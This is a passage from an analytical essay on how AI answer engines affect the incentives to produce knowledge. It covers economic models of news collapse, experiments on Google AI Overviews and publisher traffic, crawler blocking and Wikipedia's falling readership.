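More recent results are better. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test with 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Six chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the results themselves. Google objected that such questions are rare, and the test probably does understate how accurate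 the systems are in everyday use.

Some of the warnings came too late to help much. Meta AI repeated a false story whose inventors had attributed it to a French magazine, and did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation.

NPR also reports evidence for the model's central assumption, that an engine's accuracy depends on what people have published. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools are wrong more often when reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful. He and other researchers also found that an AI model's answers may improve greatly once its training data includes fact-checking articles.

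An answer engine's accuracy varies too much between subjects for a single figure to describe it. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases. An engine that fails this often should not discourage people from doing their own research, provided they know how often it fails.

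### Knowledge that depends on readers

The model protects research only when the person who does it also needs the answer, which isn't true of the reporter at the council meeting. Suppose sending her costs 500, and knowing what the council decided is worth 10 to each of 1,000 tenants. No tenant would spend 500 to find out. A newspaper that earns 1 from every tenant who visits its site would send her, because it would earn 1,000. But if 600 of the tenants get the answer from an engine instead, the newspaper would earn only 400, so it wouldn't send her and none of the tenants would learn what the council decided.

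A reliable flag does not help here. If no reporter goes, the engine correctly flags the question, but tenants who then look elsewhere find nothing to read. If a reporter does go, the flag and the 600 visits disappear as soon as her report is published. Better accuracy and flagging can therefore solve the programmer's problem without helping the newspaper.

### Creators and index funds

Jiasun Li (2024), in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?*, had already used the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox to argue that AI can't entirely replace people who create content. In his model, a fraction λ of people create content for themselves at a cost C and get a benefit R from it. The rest use AI, which costs them less, c, and gives them a benefit r that increases with λ because AI learns from what people create. AI is worth nothing if nobody creates, and almost as much as human work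 if everybody does. The mix therefore settles where both groups do equally well:

R − C = r(λ) − c

Better AI reduces the fraction of creators, but never to zero. Li also writes that this fraction falls when AI becomes more expensive to use, but his equation implies the opposite. If the cost of using AI, c, rises, then r must rise to keep the two sides equal, and that requires more creators.

Li, who teaches finance, compares creators to active investors and AI users to passive ones. In George Mason University's *What a seminal economics paper tells us about the future of creativity* (2024), he tells worried creators, "Don't be afraid. There will be room for you." His model doesn't support that reassurance for most professionals, because everyone in it creates only for their own use, whereas journalists and illustrators depend on other people wanting their work. Li leaves paid creators to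 future research and says his conclusion might change if AI could learn directly from the physical world.

The Wall Street Journal columnist Greg Ip made a similar comparison in September 2025, warning that language models could weaken the incentive to create knowledge, much as index funds may weaken the incentive to research companies. First Things' *The Mediocrity of AI* similarly predicts "less and less new knowledge" because AI has no curiosity. That prediction is too strong for fields such as mathematics and protein structure.

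The DevContentOps blog post *Why Fears of AI “Dumbing Down” Knowledge Are Misplaced* rejects Ip's analogy, arguing that active investors still set share prices because finding mispriced shares remains profitable, and that original work will likewise continue to pay. The point about investors is right, but it shows only that some research survives. That is also true in the answer-engine model, where research falls to a quarter of its earlier level.

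The analogy is weakest on the timing of the reward. An analyst who finds a cheap share can buy it before the price has fully adjusted, and she keeps her profit even if index funds later benefit from her work. A newspaper funded by advertising earns nothing from a story until it is published, and an answer engine can then retrieve it. The post also argues that AI companies need fresh human writing, which makes it more valuable. That helps writers only if the companies have to pay for it.

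For research people do for themselves, the index-fund comparison is less alarming than Ip's warning suggests. In the answer-engine model, people do less research but the engine is right just as often. Coles and colleagues found a similar pattern for share prices.

### Where the engine differs from the market

Lost research may matter more outside the share market. The supermarket analyst profits partly at other traders' expense, and Chen and colleagues note that no current market mechanism aligns the profit from such trading with its value to society. A correct answer about a drug's side effects is useful to everyone who takes the drug, and that benefit doesn't depend on anyone else losing.

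People also have more control over what they reveal to an engine. The analyst's trades give her discovery away, but the programmer can use her fix without telling anyone, and a newspaper can put its reports behind a paywall. Accurate engines could therefore reduce publication as well as research. But an engine that copies a finding can name the person who made it, which a share price cannot do.

A market without noise has no equilibrium, whereas *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes collapse as a stable state in which production has stopped and hardly any shared knowledge is left. The answer-engine model has no such state, because research always costs 2, no matter how little other people know.

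That assumption is doubtful where researchers build on each other's work. Suppose research costs 12 instead of 2 whenever fewer than 30% of questions have a current answer. Below 30%, nobody would pay 12 for an answer worth 10, so the remaining answers go stale and the share of questions with a current answer falls to zero. Above 30%, the share recovers towards 80%. The 1980 market model has no such tipping point.

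An answer engine, unlike a share price, has an owner that can pay for research. OpenAI, for example, has a content deal with News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, as Gioino mentions in the Fortune interview with Stiglitz. Suppose the engine's owner in the model could charge 100 users a year the full value of their correct answers. With a perfect T and answers that last a year, it would profit most by paying for research on each question about 21 times a year, and its engine would be right 96% of the time. That is more research than people did for themselves even with the less accurate engine. A real company can't collect the full value of its answers, though, and its competitors may be able to copy any research it pays for and publishes.

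## News reporting: a model in which accurate AI reduces the supply of facts

The newspaper in the last section stopped covering the council once an engine had taken 600 of its 1,000 readers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model a whole news industry losing readers in this way over many years. In their model, reporting also builds on earlier reporting, so a newspaper that misses this year's meetings will find next year's harder to cover. The model appeared as a working paper in September 2025 and is now a chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek.

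### How the model works

In the simplest version, all news is true. Let Q be the stock of knowledge, I the new facts that newspapers add each year, and δ the rate of staleness. The stock then changes by

dQ/dt = I − δQ

Anyone can use the stock without paying. Newspapers earn money only from advertising, in proportion to the time readers spend with them. People spend more time on news when there is more of it, but less than proportionally. The total time they spend is v × I^σ, where v measures how much they value new facts and σ is between 0 and 1. A fraction μ of that time (λ in the paper) goes to AI systems and other platforms, and newspapers share the rest according to how many new facts each one reports.

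One more fact therefore earns a newspaper (1 − μ) × v × I^(σ−1). It costs c × I^(ε−1), where ε is greater than 1 because each additional fact costs more than the last. Newspapers keep reporting until the two are equal, which gives

dQ/dt = [(1 − μ)v/c]^(1/(ε−σ)) − δQ

The exponent determines how strongly reporting responds to revenue. If it is 1, newspapers that keep half as much of their readers' time do half as much reporting. If it is 2, they do a quarter as much.

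### Collapse, tipping point and high stock

Both v and c depend on how much people already know. A reporter sent to a town that nobody has covered for years must first learn who sits on the council, and readers who have never heard of the budget may not care about an amendment to it. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet therefore assume that v/c is close to zero when the stock is very small. The ratio rises as the stock grows, because reporting costs less and readers can make more use of it, but eventually falls because the easy stories are gone and people already know most of what they need.

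The paper's graphs use ε = 1.5, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.75 and v/c = Q³e^(−0.6Q), which makes the exponent 1. If μ is 0.2 and time is in years, newspapers add 0.44 a year to a stock of 1 while staleness removes 0.75, so the stock shrinks. With a stock of 3, they add 3.57 and staleness removes 2.25, so it grows. With a stock of 8, they add 3.37 and staleness removes 6, so it shrinks again.

There are therefore three steady states, at which the stock stays constant. One is collapse, at zero. The second is a tipping point at 1.53, below which the stock shrinks to zero and above which it grows. The third is a high stock of 6.18, an interior equilibrium to which the stock returns after a small disturbance. Solving the equation for other values of μ gives these results:

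| Reading time that bypasses newspapers (μ) | Tipping point | High stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.27 | 6.93 |
| 0.2 | 1.53 | 6.18 |
| 0.4 | 2.10 | 4.98 |
| 0.5 | 3.17 | 3.50 |
| above 0.501 | none | none (only collapse) |

The paper shows these results only for μ = 0.2 and μ = 0.4, and only as curves. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real news market, so the table is not a forecast. Li objects that without a realistic calibration, readers can't tell how large the effects might be. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet list μ among the quantities that researchers still need to measure. *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a survey in which 10% of consumers worldwide used standalone chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. But that is a share of people, not of reading time, and it leaves out AI summaries in search engines.

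### What happens as readers leave

A higher μ always lowers the stock, since it reduces what newspapers earn from each fact and changes nothing else. The stock falls faster as μ rises. When μ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, newspapers keep a quarter less of their readers' time and the high stock falls by 19%. A further rise to 0.5 lowers it by another 30%, and almost any increase beyond that leads to collapse.

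The industry also becomes more fragile before it collapses. With μ at 0.2, a temporary shock, such as a recession that closes many newspapers, would have to destroy 75% of the stock to push it below the tipping point. With μ at 0.5, a loss of 10% would be enough.

A collapse might look like an ordinary decline for a long time. If μ jumps from 0.2 to 0.55, the stock takes about six years to halve, because newspapers are still replacing most of what goes stale. The second halving takes a little under five years, and the third takes about a year and a half.

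### Better access to a smaller stock

AI also makes existing knowledge easier to find, understand and pass on. In the model, γ (gamma) measures this efficiency, and it was 1 in the calculations so far. A higher γ reduces the value of new facts, because learning something first is less of an advantage if everyone else learns it soon afterwards. But it also makes reporting cheaper, so it could either raise or lower the stock.

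In the paper's example, v and c depend on γQ, so better access affects newspapers the same way a larger stock would. Raising γ from 1 to 1.4 increases reporting when the stock is small and reduces it when the stock is large. With μ at 0.2, the high stock falls from 6.18 to 5.21. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet compare this to the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, because improving the flow of information has reduced the amount people produce.

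People may still be better informed, because each can use more of the information that exists. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet describe the stock of information as a pie and γ as the share each person can reach, and they measure welfare by γQ. When γ rises to 1.4, everyone's slice immediately grows from 6.18 to 8.65, and "everyone praises the transformative role of the new technology". Reporting then falls, which shrinks the pie. The paper leaves open whether people end up with more or less than they had at the start, but it illustrates a case in which they end up with less.

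That case is impossible if v and c depend only on γQ. Suppose γQ had fallen back to its old level. Newspapers would then do as much reporting as before, but the stock would be smaller, so staleness would remove less of it and the stock would grow. γQ therefore has to settle above its old level, in this example at 7.29.

The pessimistic case does follow from the formula printed with the graphs, γQ³e^(−0.6γQ), which multiplies Q³ by γ rather than by γ³. With that formula, the stock falls to 3.37 and the slice to 4.72, and collapse becomes unavoidable once μ exceeds 0.30 instead of 0.50. So whether better access helps or harms people in the long run depends on exactly how it affects the incentive to report, and the paper provides no evidence about that effect.

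If v and c depend only on γQ and the exponent is 1, people end up better informed when γ × (1 − μ) rises. This is the threshold Li asks for, at which the gains from AI outweigh the loss of readers. A γ of 1.4 would make up for a fall in newspapers' share of reading time from 80% to 57%. If μ rose only to 0.4, the stock would be 27% smaller than before AI, but the slice would be slightly larger, at 6.35.

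Cheaper reporting could similarly offset the loss of readers. In an earlier draft, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that lower costs normally increase production, but that newspapers now also keep less of the value of what they produce. With an exponent of 1, halving c would exactly offset a fall in newspapers' share of reading time from 80% to 40%. Software can transcribe the council meeting and help draft the article, but many stories still require hours of interviews and checking, so the cost of original reporting seems unlikely to halve.

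### Errors as a brake

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, like Li, think that AI errors currently act as a "natural brake" on the loss of readers. They argue that the incentive to report would disappear if AI became reliable enough for everyone to get all their information through it.

This argument is plausible, but the equations don't include accuracy, and μ stays the same however little new reporting AI systems have to draw on. In the answer-engine model of the last section, accuracy fell along with the stock. Setting μ = 0.1Q, for example, would add the same feedback to the news model, because people would then rely on AI more when it has more reporting to draw on.

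At the old stock of 6.18, μ would then be 0.62, and the stock would collapse if μ stayed there. As the stock shrinks, however, the answers get worse and readers return to newspapers, so the stock settles at about 4.5, with μ at 0.45. But if people rely on AI twice as much at any given stock (μ = 0.2Q, up to a maximum of 1), they return too slowly and the stock collapses. AI that was more accurate, or merely sounded accurate, could have this effect, because people would trust its answers even when they rested on little recent reporting.

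AI errors also slow the loss of newspaper readers more in some uses than in others. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) warns that a model may answer factual questions well in English but fail to retrieve news in other languages, or do well on straightforward questions but accept false premises in others. Newspapers in smaller languages may therefore keep their readers for longer.

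### When some of the news is false

The full model also allows newspapers to publish false stories, which are cheaper to produce than true ones. A fraction ω of readers can recognise and ignore false stories, while the rest can't tell the difference. Let θ be the cost of a false story relative to a true one. If both groups value news equally, the paper's condition for an entirely truthful market simplifies to ω + θ > 1. If 60% of readers can recognise false stories, such stories appear once they cost less than 40% as much as true ones.

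Below that level, false stories spread quickly. At a relative cost of 30%, they make up 59% of new stories, and with μ still at 0.2 the stock of true information falls from 6.18 to about 4.75. AI clearly makes falsehoods cheaper to produce. It can help people detect them as well as disguise them, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet presume that it is helping more with disguise. In Ethosfera's *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz says society is in the mixed equilibrium, with "lots of good information, but also a lot of garbage". False news is a separate danger from the paradox, but it leaves the news industry less able to withstand a loss of readers.

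### Subscriptions and reputation

Readers in the model never pay for news, but losing visits can also hurt a newspaper that sells subscriptions, because many people come to subscribe through visits. In *Who really pays to produce information?*, mattdpearce adds that publishers need visits to justify philanthropic funding.

Liu and Zhu model a market in which people do pay, and find that AI can hurt producers before it takes any readers. Unreliable AI has no effect. Moderately reliable AI gives readers an alternative, so producers must lower their prices to keep all their readers. The AI's errors may therefore stop readers from leaving a newspaper without fully protecting its income.

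Once AI is reliable enough to attract readers, it draws away the readers each publication suited least. Producers then focus on their remaining audience, offering less of the information that everybody values and more that appeals to particular tastes. A newspaper might drop the council meeting and write more for its most devoted subscribers. When Liu and Zhu let AI learn from what producers publish, producers gain another reason to cut back on widely useful information, because it improves the AI they compete with. Each producer in their model divides a limited capacity between kinds of information, so the results concern what it reports rather than how much.

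Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also leave out reputation. The newspapers in their model consider only the current year's profit, whereas a real newspaper may pay for an expensive investigation because readers will trust the paper for years afterwards. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a field experiment by Campante and colleagues in which concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered trust in news generally but increased demand for the most trusted sources. Some newspapers could therefore gain readers as AI spreads, but gains for a few large newspapers wouldn't pay for a reporter in every town.

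The model also treats each newspaper as too small to affect the total stock, so each ignores its own contribution. But if a town's only newspaper covers the council this year, it makes its own reporting cheaper next year, which gives it a reason to report more than the model predicts. The model also assumes that no two newspapers report the same fact. But twenty reporters may attend one press conference, and the public would lose little if ten of them stayed away.

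### When AI companies and publishers respond

The model takes the rise in μ as given rather than as anyone's choice. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest in a footnote that a monopoly AI company would limit how many readers it took because it will need new reporting, while competing companies might not. As a rough estimate from their calibration, a monopolist whose income was proportional to μ × Q would earn most in the long run with μ at about 0.44. The high stock would then be 4.6, and a shock that halved it would bring the industry to the edge of collapse.

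Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, models competition between search engines that draw on the same supply of readable web pages. Each engine chooses how much of a page's value to keep without sending visitors to the page. Above a certain threshold, publishers can't afford to replace pages as fast as they lose their value, and the supply of readable pages dies out. A single engine run for the long term stays below the threshold. When there are several, an engine that takes less bears the whole loss itself but shares the benefit with its competitors. They therefore all take more, and they approach the threshold as their number grows. Engines optimized only for the quality of today's answers can go past it.

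Publishers in Peyronnet's model can also block the engines. The best ones do so first, because they can earn the most from subscriptions and licences, and the pages left for the engines get worse. Blocking can also reduce the costs of automated traffic and attract readers who want fresh material that AI might miss, according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025). The collapse in Peyronnet's model is less drastic than in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's, because reporting that moves behind a paywall still exists, even though the engines and people who don't subscribe lose access to it.

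### Whether collapse follows from the assumptions

Collapse is possible because of the assumed shape of v/c. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet assume that v/c is zero when the stock is zero because "one cannot simply produce information without any knowledge", so an industry with no stock never recovers. In their calibration, v/c also rises slowly at first, which creates a tipping point. Peyronnet's model has a threshold for how much the engines take but no tipping point in the stock. If the engines stay below that threshold, even a very small supply of pages recovers.

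The collapse disappears if v/c has a different shape, such as 236e^(−0.6Q), which makes the first facts the most worthwhile to report. With μ at 0.2, the stock settles at 6.18, as before. With μ at 0.6, where the original calibration leads to collapse, it settles at 5.3, and with μ at 0.9 it settles at 3.6. Losing readers still reduces the supply of facts, but the stock reaches zero only if newspapers lose every reader.

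Which shape is more realistic probably depends on the kind of reporting. A reporter can write a useful account of tonight's council meeting without having read last year's coverage, so routine news should recover if readers return. But she could hardly trace a bribe through ten years of city contracts without earlier reporting, so a tipping point is much more plausible for such investigations.

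## Publishers and Wikipedia: lost visits and who gets cited

In the news models, reporting shrinks because readers get their facts from AI instead of the newspaper. Several research teams have tried to measure how many readers do this by recording what people click on. The best evidence concerns Google's AI Overviews, because it comes from a randomized experiment.

### An experiment with AI Overviews

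Comparing searches with and without an AI Overview can mislead, because Google decides which searches get one. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages That Produce an AI Overview* (2026) reports that people clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. Part of that gap may come from the kinds of searches involved, since someone who asks how many ounces there are in a pound might not have clicked on anything even without an Overview.

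Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran a randomized experiment with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension for two weeks in early 2026. For 396 of them, the extension only recorded their activity. For another 374, it deleted each AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of the people in these two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one.

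Google offered an Overview for about 41% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked unpaid links to other websites 0.37 times per search, compared with 0.62 for people whose Overview was hidden, according to PPC Land's account of the June 2026 revision. The Overview therefore reduced these clicks by about 40% and raised the share of searches without any such click from 54% to 73%. On searches for which Google offered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the extension only hid Overviews. Clicks on ads and the number of searches did not measurably change.

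Most searches had no Overview, so the figures imply a smaller loss across all searches, about 16% of websites' unpaid visits from Google. If Google showed an Overview on every search and people reacted in the same way, the loss would approach 40%.

Almost all of the loss came from Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts most of them. Hiding one of these raised clicks by 88%, while hiding one further down made no difference. The first ordinary result gained the most, from 0.12 to 0.23 clicks per search, so the highest-ranked sites have the most to lose. But Google chooses where to put each Overview, and the ones lower down may answer different kinds of question.

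This is good evidence for Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's theft effect, because Overviews draw on other websites and the experiment changed only whether people saw them on the page. But the experiment did not vary how accurate the Overviews were, and the paradox arises only if better answers draw more visits away from other sites than worse ones do. Two studies by the marketing-software company Ahrefs fit that prediction. As PPC Land reports, Ahrefs estimated that an Overview reduced clicks on the top-ranked page by 34.5% in April 2025 and by 58% in February 2026. Overviews have also become more accurate, but Google has meanwhile changed which searches get one, and people have had time to get used to them. Any of these changes could explain the larger loss.

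### Whether the lost clicks mattered

Google replies that Overviews mostly remove low-value clicks. Liz Reid, its head of search, has called the remaining ones "higher-quality clicks". If she is right, people who click after seeing an Overview should be more interested in the page they reach. Agarwal and Sen compared how often people in each group pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds, and how long they stayed, and found no meaningful difference on any of the three. The group without Overviews made many more clicks of the same average quality, so the clicks that Overviews removed must have been about as good as the ones that remained.

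At the end of the two weeks, the two groups also rated Google almost the same for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews divert traffic without improving users' experience. That conclusion is less convincing than their results on clicks, because someone who saves twenty seconds on a few dozen searches may not rate Google any higher on a five-point scale, especially if she didn't notice the change.

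A bigger change did affect the ratings. The extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every search. They rated their satisfaction more than a point lower than the first group, whose average was about 4. They also clicked through to other websites less often, 0.36 times per search compared with 0.53. But many people in this group removed the extension or found a way around it, so those who stayed may not be typical.

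### What people stop visiting when they use chatbots

Overviews reduce the number of clicks after a search, but a chatbot can replace the search altogether. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses Comscore records of browsing on American households' desktop computers. Between October 2024 and July 2025, 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to another website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. About three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another website in those ten months.

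These percentages overstate what websites lose. People also use ChatGPT for tasks that might never have sent them to a website, such as drafting letters or doing calculations. Comscore doesn't record what people type, so Shi and colleagues guessed at the task from the other sites each household visited within fifteen minutes. The gap between ChatGPT and Google was just as wide when they compared sessions with similar nearby browsing, but that browsing is only a rough guide to what someone wanted.

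The loss to websites therefore depends on how many searches ChatGPT replaces. Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*, followed 2,041 American households that started using chatbots regularly between December 2022 and December 2023, and compared them with households that had not started yet. The new users searched about as much as before for some twenty weeks, then made 21.7% fewer searches than before they started. Shi and colleagues found a larger fall of about 39% in their more recent data, after a brief rise. But households choose when to start using a chatbot, so a fall in searches may have another cause. Someone beginning a new job might try ChatGPT and search a great deal in the same month, then search less once she has settled in, even if ChatGPT replaced none of her searches.

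OpenAI offered a way around this problem when it opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account on February 5, 2025. Shi and colleagues compared 945 households that had already used ChatGPT without an account with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. An earlier version of the paper, which PPC Land described in July 2026, estimated that ordinary searches fell 9.4% as a result. The November version finds no detectable change overall, but it finds a fall of 3.7 searches a week, or 36%, among households that had searched relatively little before.

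That last figure is hard to attribute entirely to ChatGPT, because the same households added only about 0.11 ChatGPT sessions a week, or one every nine weeks. To account for the rest, ChatGPT's web search would have to have made their existing sessions replace several searches each week. ChatGPT probably replaces some searches, but these comparisons don't establish how many.

Padilla and colleagues also found that the new users typed fewer questions and long queries into search engines but searched for particular websites by name as often as before. Their visits to the 500 most popular sites held steady, while their visits to smaller ones fell. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that the new users loaded 41.8% fewer pages from the smallest sites, some 4.5 million that together account for a quarter of web traffic. They also visited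 education sites less and saw fewer of the display advertisements that pay for much of the web.

Their visits to news sites did not change, partly because almost all chatbots in 2023 answered from old training data and could not look up current news. News sites have since lost much of that protection, because chatbots can now retrieve current information.

### Reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole decline

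Some evidence is more favourable to AI. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) used Comscore records from 2019 to 2024 and found that people who started using chatbots went on to visit more distinct websites. They also searched more for a while, which matches the brief rise that Shi and colleagues found. This finding and the losses at small sites could both be true, since a person can open more sites while loading fewer pages on each.

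Duch-Brown, Peukert and colleagues, in *Does AI Displace or Complement Web Traffic?*, explain how AI summaries could increase total visits. A summary tells people something useful before they click, so a smaller share of them click and those who do look at fewer pages. But if the summary introduces a site to many more people than an ordinary list of links would, the site can still gain visitors.

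For this to make up for the 16% loss from Overviews, people would have to make about 19% more searches, or see many more sites for each search. Agarwal and Sen found no increase in searches, although their two-week experiment may have been too short for people to change their habits. Reid wrote in August 2025 that total clicks from Google to websites were "relatively stable". Even if she is right, the experiment shows that websites would have received more visits without Overviews.

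News sites were also losing readers for other reasons. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* tracks 30 large news sites and finds a modest fall in visits in early 2023. At first, the sites mainly lost direct visitors, while visits from search engines held steady. Search visits began to fall only after Google launched Overviews in May 2024, and Google also changed its ranking of results that August. Business Insider's search visits fell 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but two of those three years came before Overviews launched.

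UCLA Anderson Review quotes another figure, from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, that also suggests a wider cause: the share of people clicking on unpaid results fell by 41% in a year even on searches without an Overview. A publisher therefore can't tell from its own traffic records how much it has lost to Overviews. The experiment estimated the loss from Overviews alone, at least for desktop users, and found it to be much smaller than the losses some publishers report.

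### What a citation is worth

The links that Google and OpenAI attach to their answers bring few visitors. In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside Google's AI Overviews received about 8% of all clicks.

ChatGPT sends few visitors to other websites, and it sends them to a different mix of sites than Google does. Shi and colleagues found that reference sites' share of referrals was 13 percentage points higher from ChatGPT than from Google, and academic sites' share was 5 points higher. The share going to ad-supported sites was 27.5 points lower. People who open a link from ChatGPT often seem to want something the answer can't provide, such as a full research paper or a working tool. When people visited programming or academic sites around the time of a ChatGPT session, the session led to an outside website about 13% of the time, well above the average.

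ChatGPT's referrals are also spread over more sites than Google's. Shi and colleagues measured this with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each site's share of visits, which is close to zero when many sites have small shares and 1 when a single site gets every visit. The index was 0.0055 for ChatGPT and 0.0191 for Google, roughly what it would be if ChatGPT's visits were split equally among 180 sites and Google's among 50. Within a single household, however, ChatGPT's visits were no more spread out than Google's, so the difference seems to arise because different households go to different specialist sites.

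Small publishers gained little from this because ChatGPT sent so few visits to websites. In ten months, the households in the data made about 168,000 visits to websites from ChatGPT and 31 million from Google, or one for every 187 from Google. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that ChatGPT handled a fifth as many searches as Google, counting only requests for which it searched the web.

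A newspaper may be cited thousands of times without anyone clicking, so counting visits does not show which sources AI answers cite. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) notes that Overviews often cite Wikipedia. Citations can also go to the wrong source, since the linked pages often failed to support even the correct Overviews that Oumi checked. In some of those cases, whoever discovered the fact may have received neither a visit nor credit.

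A citation that nobody clicks earns a newspaper no advertising revenue, but it might remind people that the newspaper exists and lead some of them to visit or subscribe later. Publishers that block AI companies provide a rough test of this idea.

### Publishers that blocked AI crawlers

AI companies collect web pages with programs called crawlers. A website can ask particular crawlers to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt, but compliance is voluntary. From mid-2023, about 75% of the large news sites in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with fewer than 10% of leading retailers.

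The sites blocked crawlers at different times, so the study compared each one with sites that blocked later or never. Sites that blocked lost about 7% of their visits over the next six weeks. Two services that estimate web traffic gave similar figures. Comscore's panel of real households did too, which suggests that the missing visitors were not just robots, but its estimate was imprecise, with a range from a 14% fall to a 2% rise. Smaller publishers showed no clear fall. Traffic had not been falling unusually fast before the blocks, so publishers do not seem to have blocked crawlers because they were already losing visitors.

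The study's preferred explanation is that chatbots mentioned these newspapers less often once they had blocked the crawlers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. If that is right, a mention has some value even when nobody clicks on it. But the timing makes this doubtful. Most of the sites blocked the crawlers in the second half of 2023, when, as Padilla and colleagues note, almost all chatbots answered from fixed training data and gave no links. A newspaper that blocked a crawler in September could hardly have disappeared from such answers by October. The loss of visits also stops being statistically significant after about twenty weeks. Something else the publishers did at the time may have caused the loss, though the study found no other important change to their robots.txt files.

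Blocking did not win readers back either, and there is little reason to expect it to. If a newspaper blocks an answer engine from reading its report on a council meeting, the engine can probably find the same facts on a site that has repeated them. Agarwal and Sen similarly point out that when a publisher opts out of Overviews, Google can still show one based on other pages, and people who see it still click less.

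This limits what regulators can achieve by giving publishers a choice. In June 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let publishers keep their content out of its AI search features, and gave it up to nine months to comply. Until then, publishers that blocked Google's crawler would also have disappeared from its ordinary search results, as UCLA Anderson Review explains. The new option should help publishers whose information nobody else has, but it will do little for the rest unless most of their competitors opt out too.

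### How many readers Wikipedia has lost

Wikipedia is written by volunteers, carries no advertising, is free to read, and lets anyone copy its articles. It loses no sales when it loses a visit, so it is a useful case for separating the loss of readers from the loss of revenue.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used the staggered release of Google's AI Overviews to estimate their effect on Wikipedia's readership. Google began testing Overviews in the United States in March 2024 but did not extend them to India, Indonesia, Japan and Brazil until August. The study compares visits to 52,262 English articles with visits to the same articles in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese, over the 146 days before the test began and the 146 days after. Its main estimate is that Overviews reduced visits to the English articles by about 15%.

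That estimate depends heavily on how many views the English articles would have lost without Overviews. They averaged 1,458 views a day before March and 1,216 afterwards, a fall of 242, or 17%. Views of the articles in the other four languages also fell, from about 153 a day to 133. The 15% figure assumes that without Overviews an English article would have lost the same number of views as the others, about 21 a day. But the English articles started with almost ten times as many views. If they would have lost the same percentage as the others, about 13.5%, Overviews account for a fall of only 3.5%.

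Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan report the 3.5% figure as a check, along with 8.1% from a third method. They prefer the 15% figure because a publisher's revenue depends on the number of views. This justifies expressing the result in views, but it doesn't justify assuming that a large audience and a small one would lose the same number of people.

Agarwal and Sen's experiment with Overviews also suggests that 15% is too high. Search engines supply 70–80% of Wikipedia's visits. If every reader of the English edition had been American, and Overviews in 2024 had been as common and removed as many clicks as in the experiment, Wikipedia would have lost about 12% of its visits. Its topics may trigger Overviews more often than most searches do, but many of the edition's readers live outside the United States, and Google was only testing the feature for the first two months. The true effect in 2024 was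 probably well below 15%.

The loss of visits was largest for articles on culture, which includes celebrities and films, and smallest for those on science and technology. A short summary is enough for someone who wants to know who directed a film, but it is less often enough for someone trying to understand how a vaccine works.

Wikipedia's readership has continued to fall. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in 2025 that views by humans were down about 8% from the year before. The foundation blamed both generative AI and social media. The figure has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how much of the fall AI caused.

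### The paradox of reuse

Wikipedia's supporters called this danger the "paradox of reuse" before chatbots became popular. The idea is usually traced to a 2015 talk by Dario Taraborelli, then head of research at the Wikimedia Foundation. Google had begun to show facts from Wikipedia in boxes beside its search results, and phone assistants were reading them aloud. Such reuse serves Wikipedia's goal of spreading knowledge, but it also means fewer people need to visit the site, where Wikipedia finds most of its new editors and donors. If too few visitors become editors, the articles get worse, and so does everything that relies on them.

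Two years later, the computer scientists Connor McMahon, Isaac Johnson and Brent Hecht tested part of this argument by altering people's search results. They found that Google's results were less useful without Wikipedia and that Wikipedia depended on Google for visits, but that Google's boxes were reducing those visits.

The paradox of reuse resembles the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox, since in both cases people stop contributing because others can get the result without them. But while analysts stop doing research because it no longer pays, Wikipedia editors were never paid, and existing ones may carry on as before. Wikipedia instead loses corrections from people who would have noticed and fixed a mistake in an article, but never saw the article because an AI system had already answered their question.

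A fall in reading need not cause an equal fall in editing, because someone who only wanted an actor's date of birth was unlikely to become an editor. Wikipedia could lose many such visits with little harm. Padilla and colleagues found no significant change in how often chatbot users visited it in 2023.

Other evidence suggests that editing does suffer. Padilla and colleagues cite research by Lyu and colleagues on popular new Wikipedia articles. After ChatGPT launched, articles that resembled what it could write lost more views than other articles, and people edited them less. The research compares articles with each other, so some editors may simply have moved to subjects that ChatGPT covered badly.

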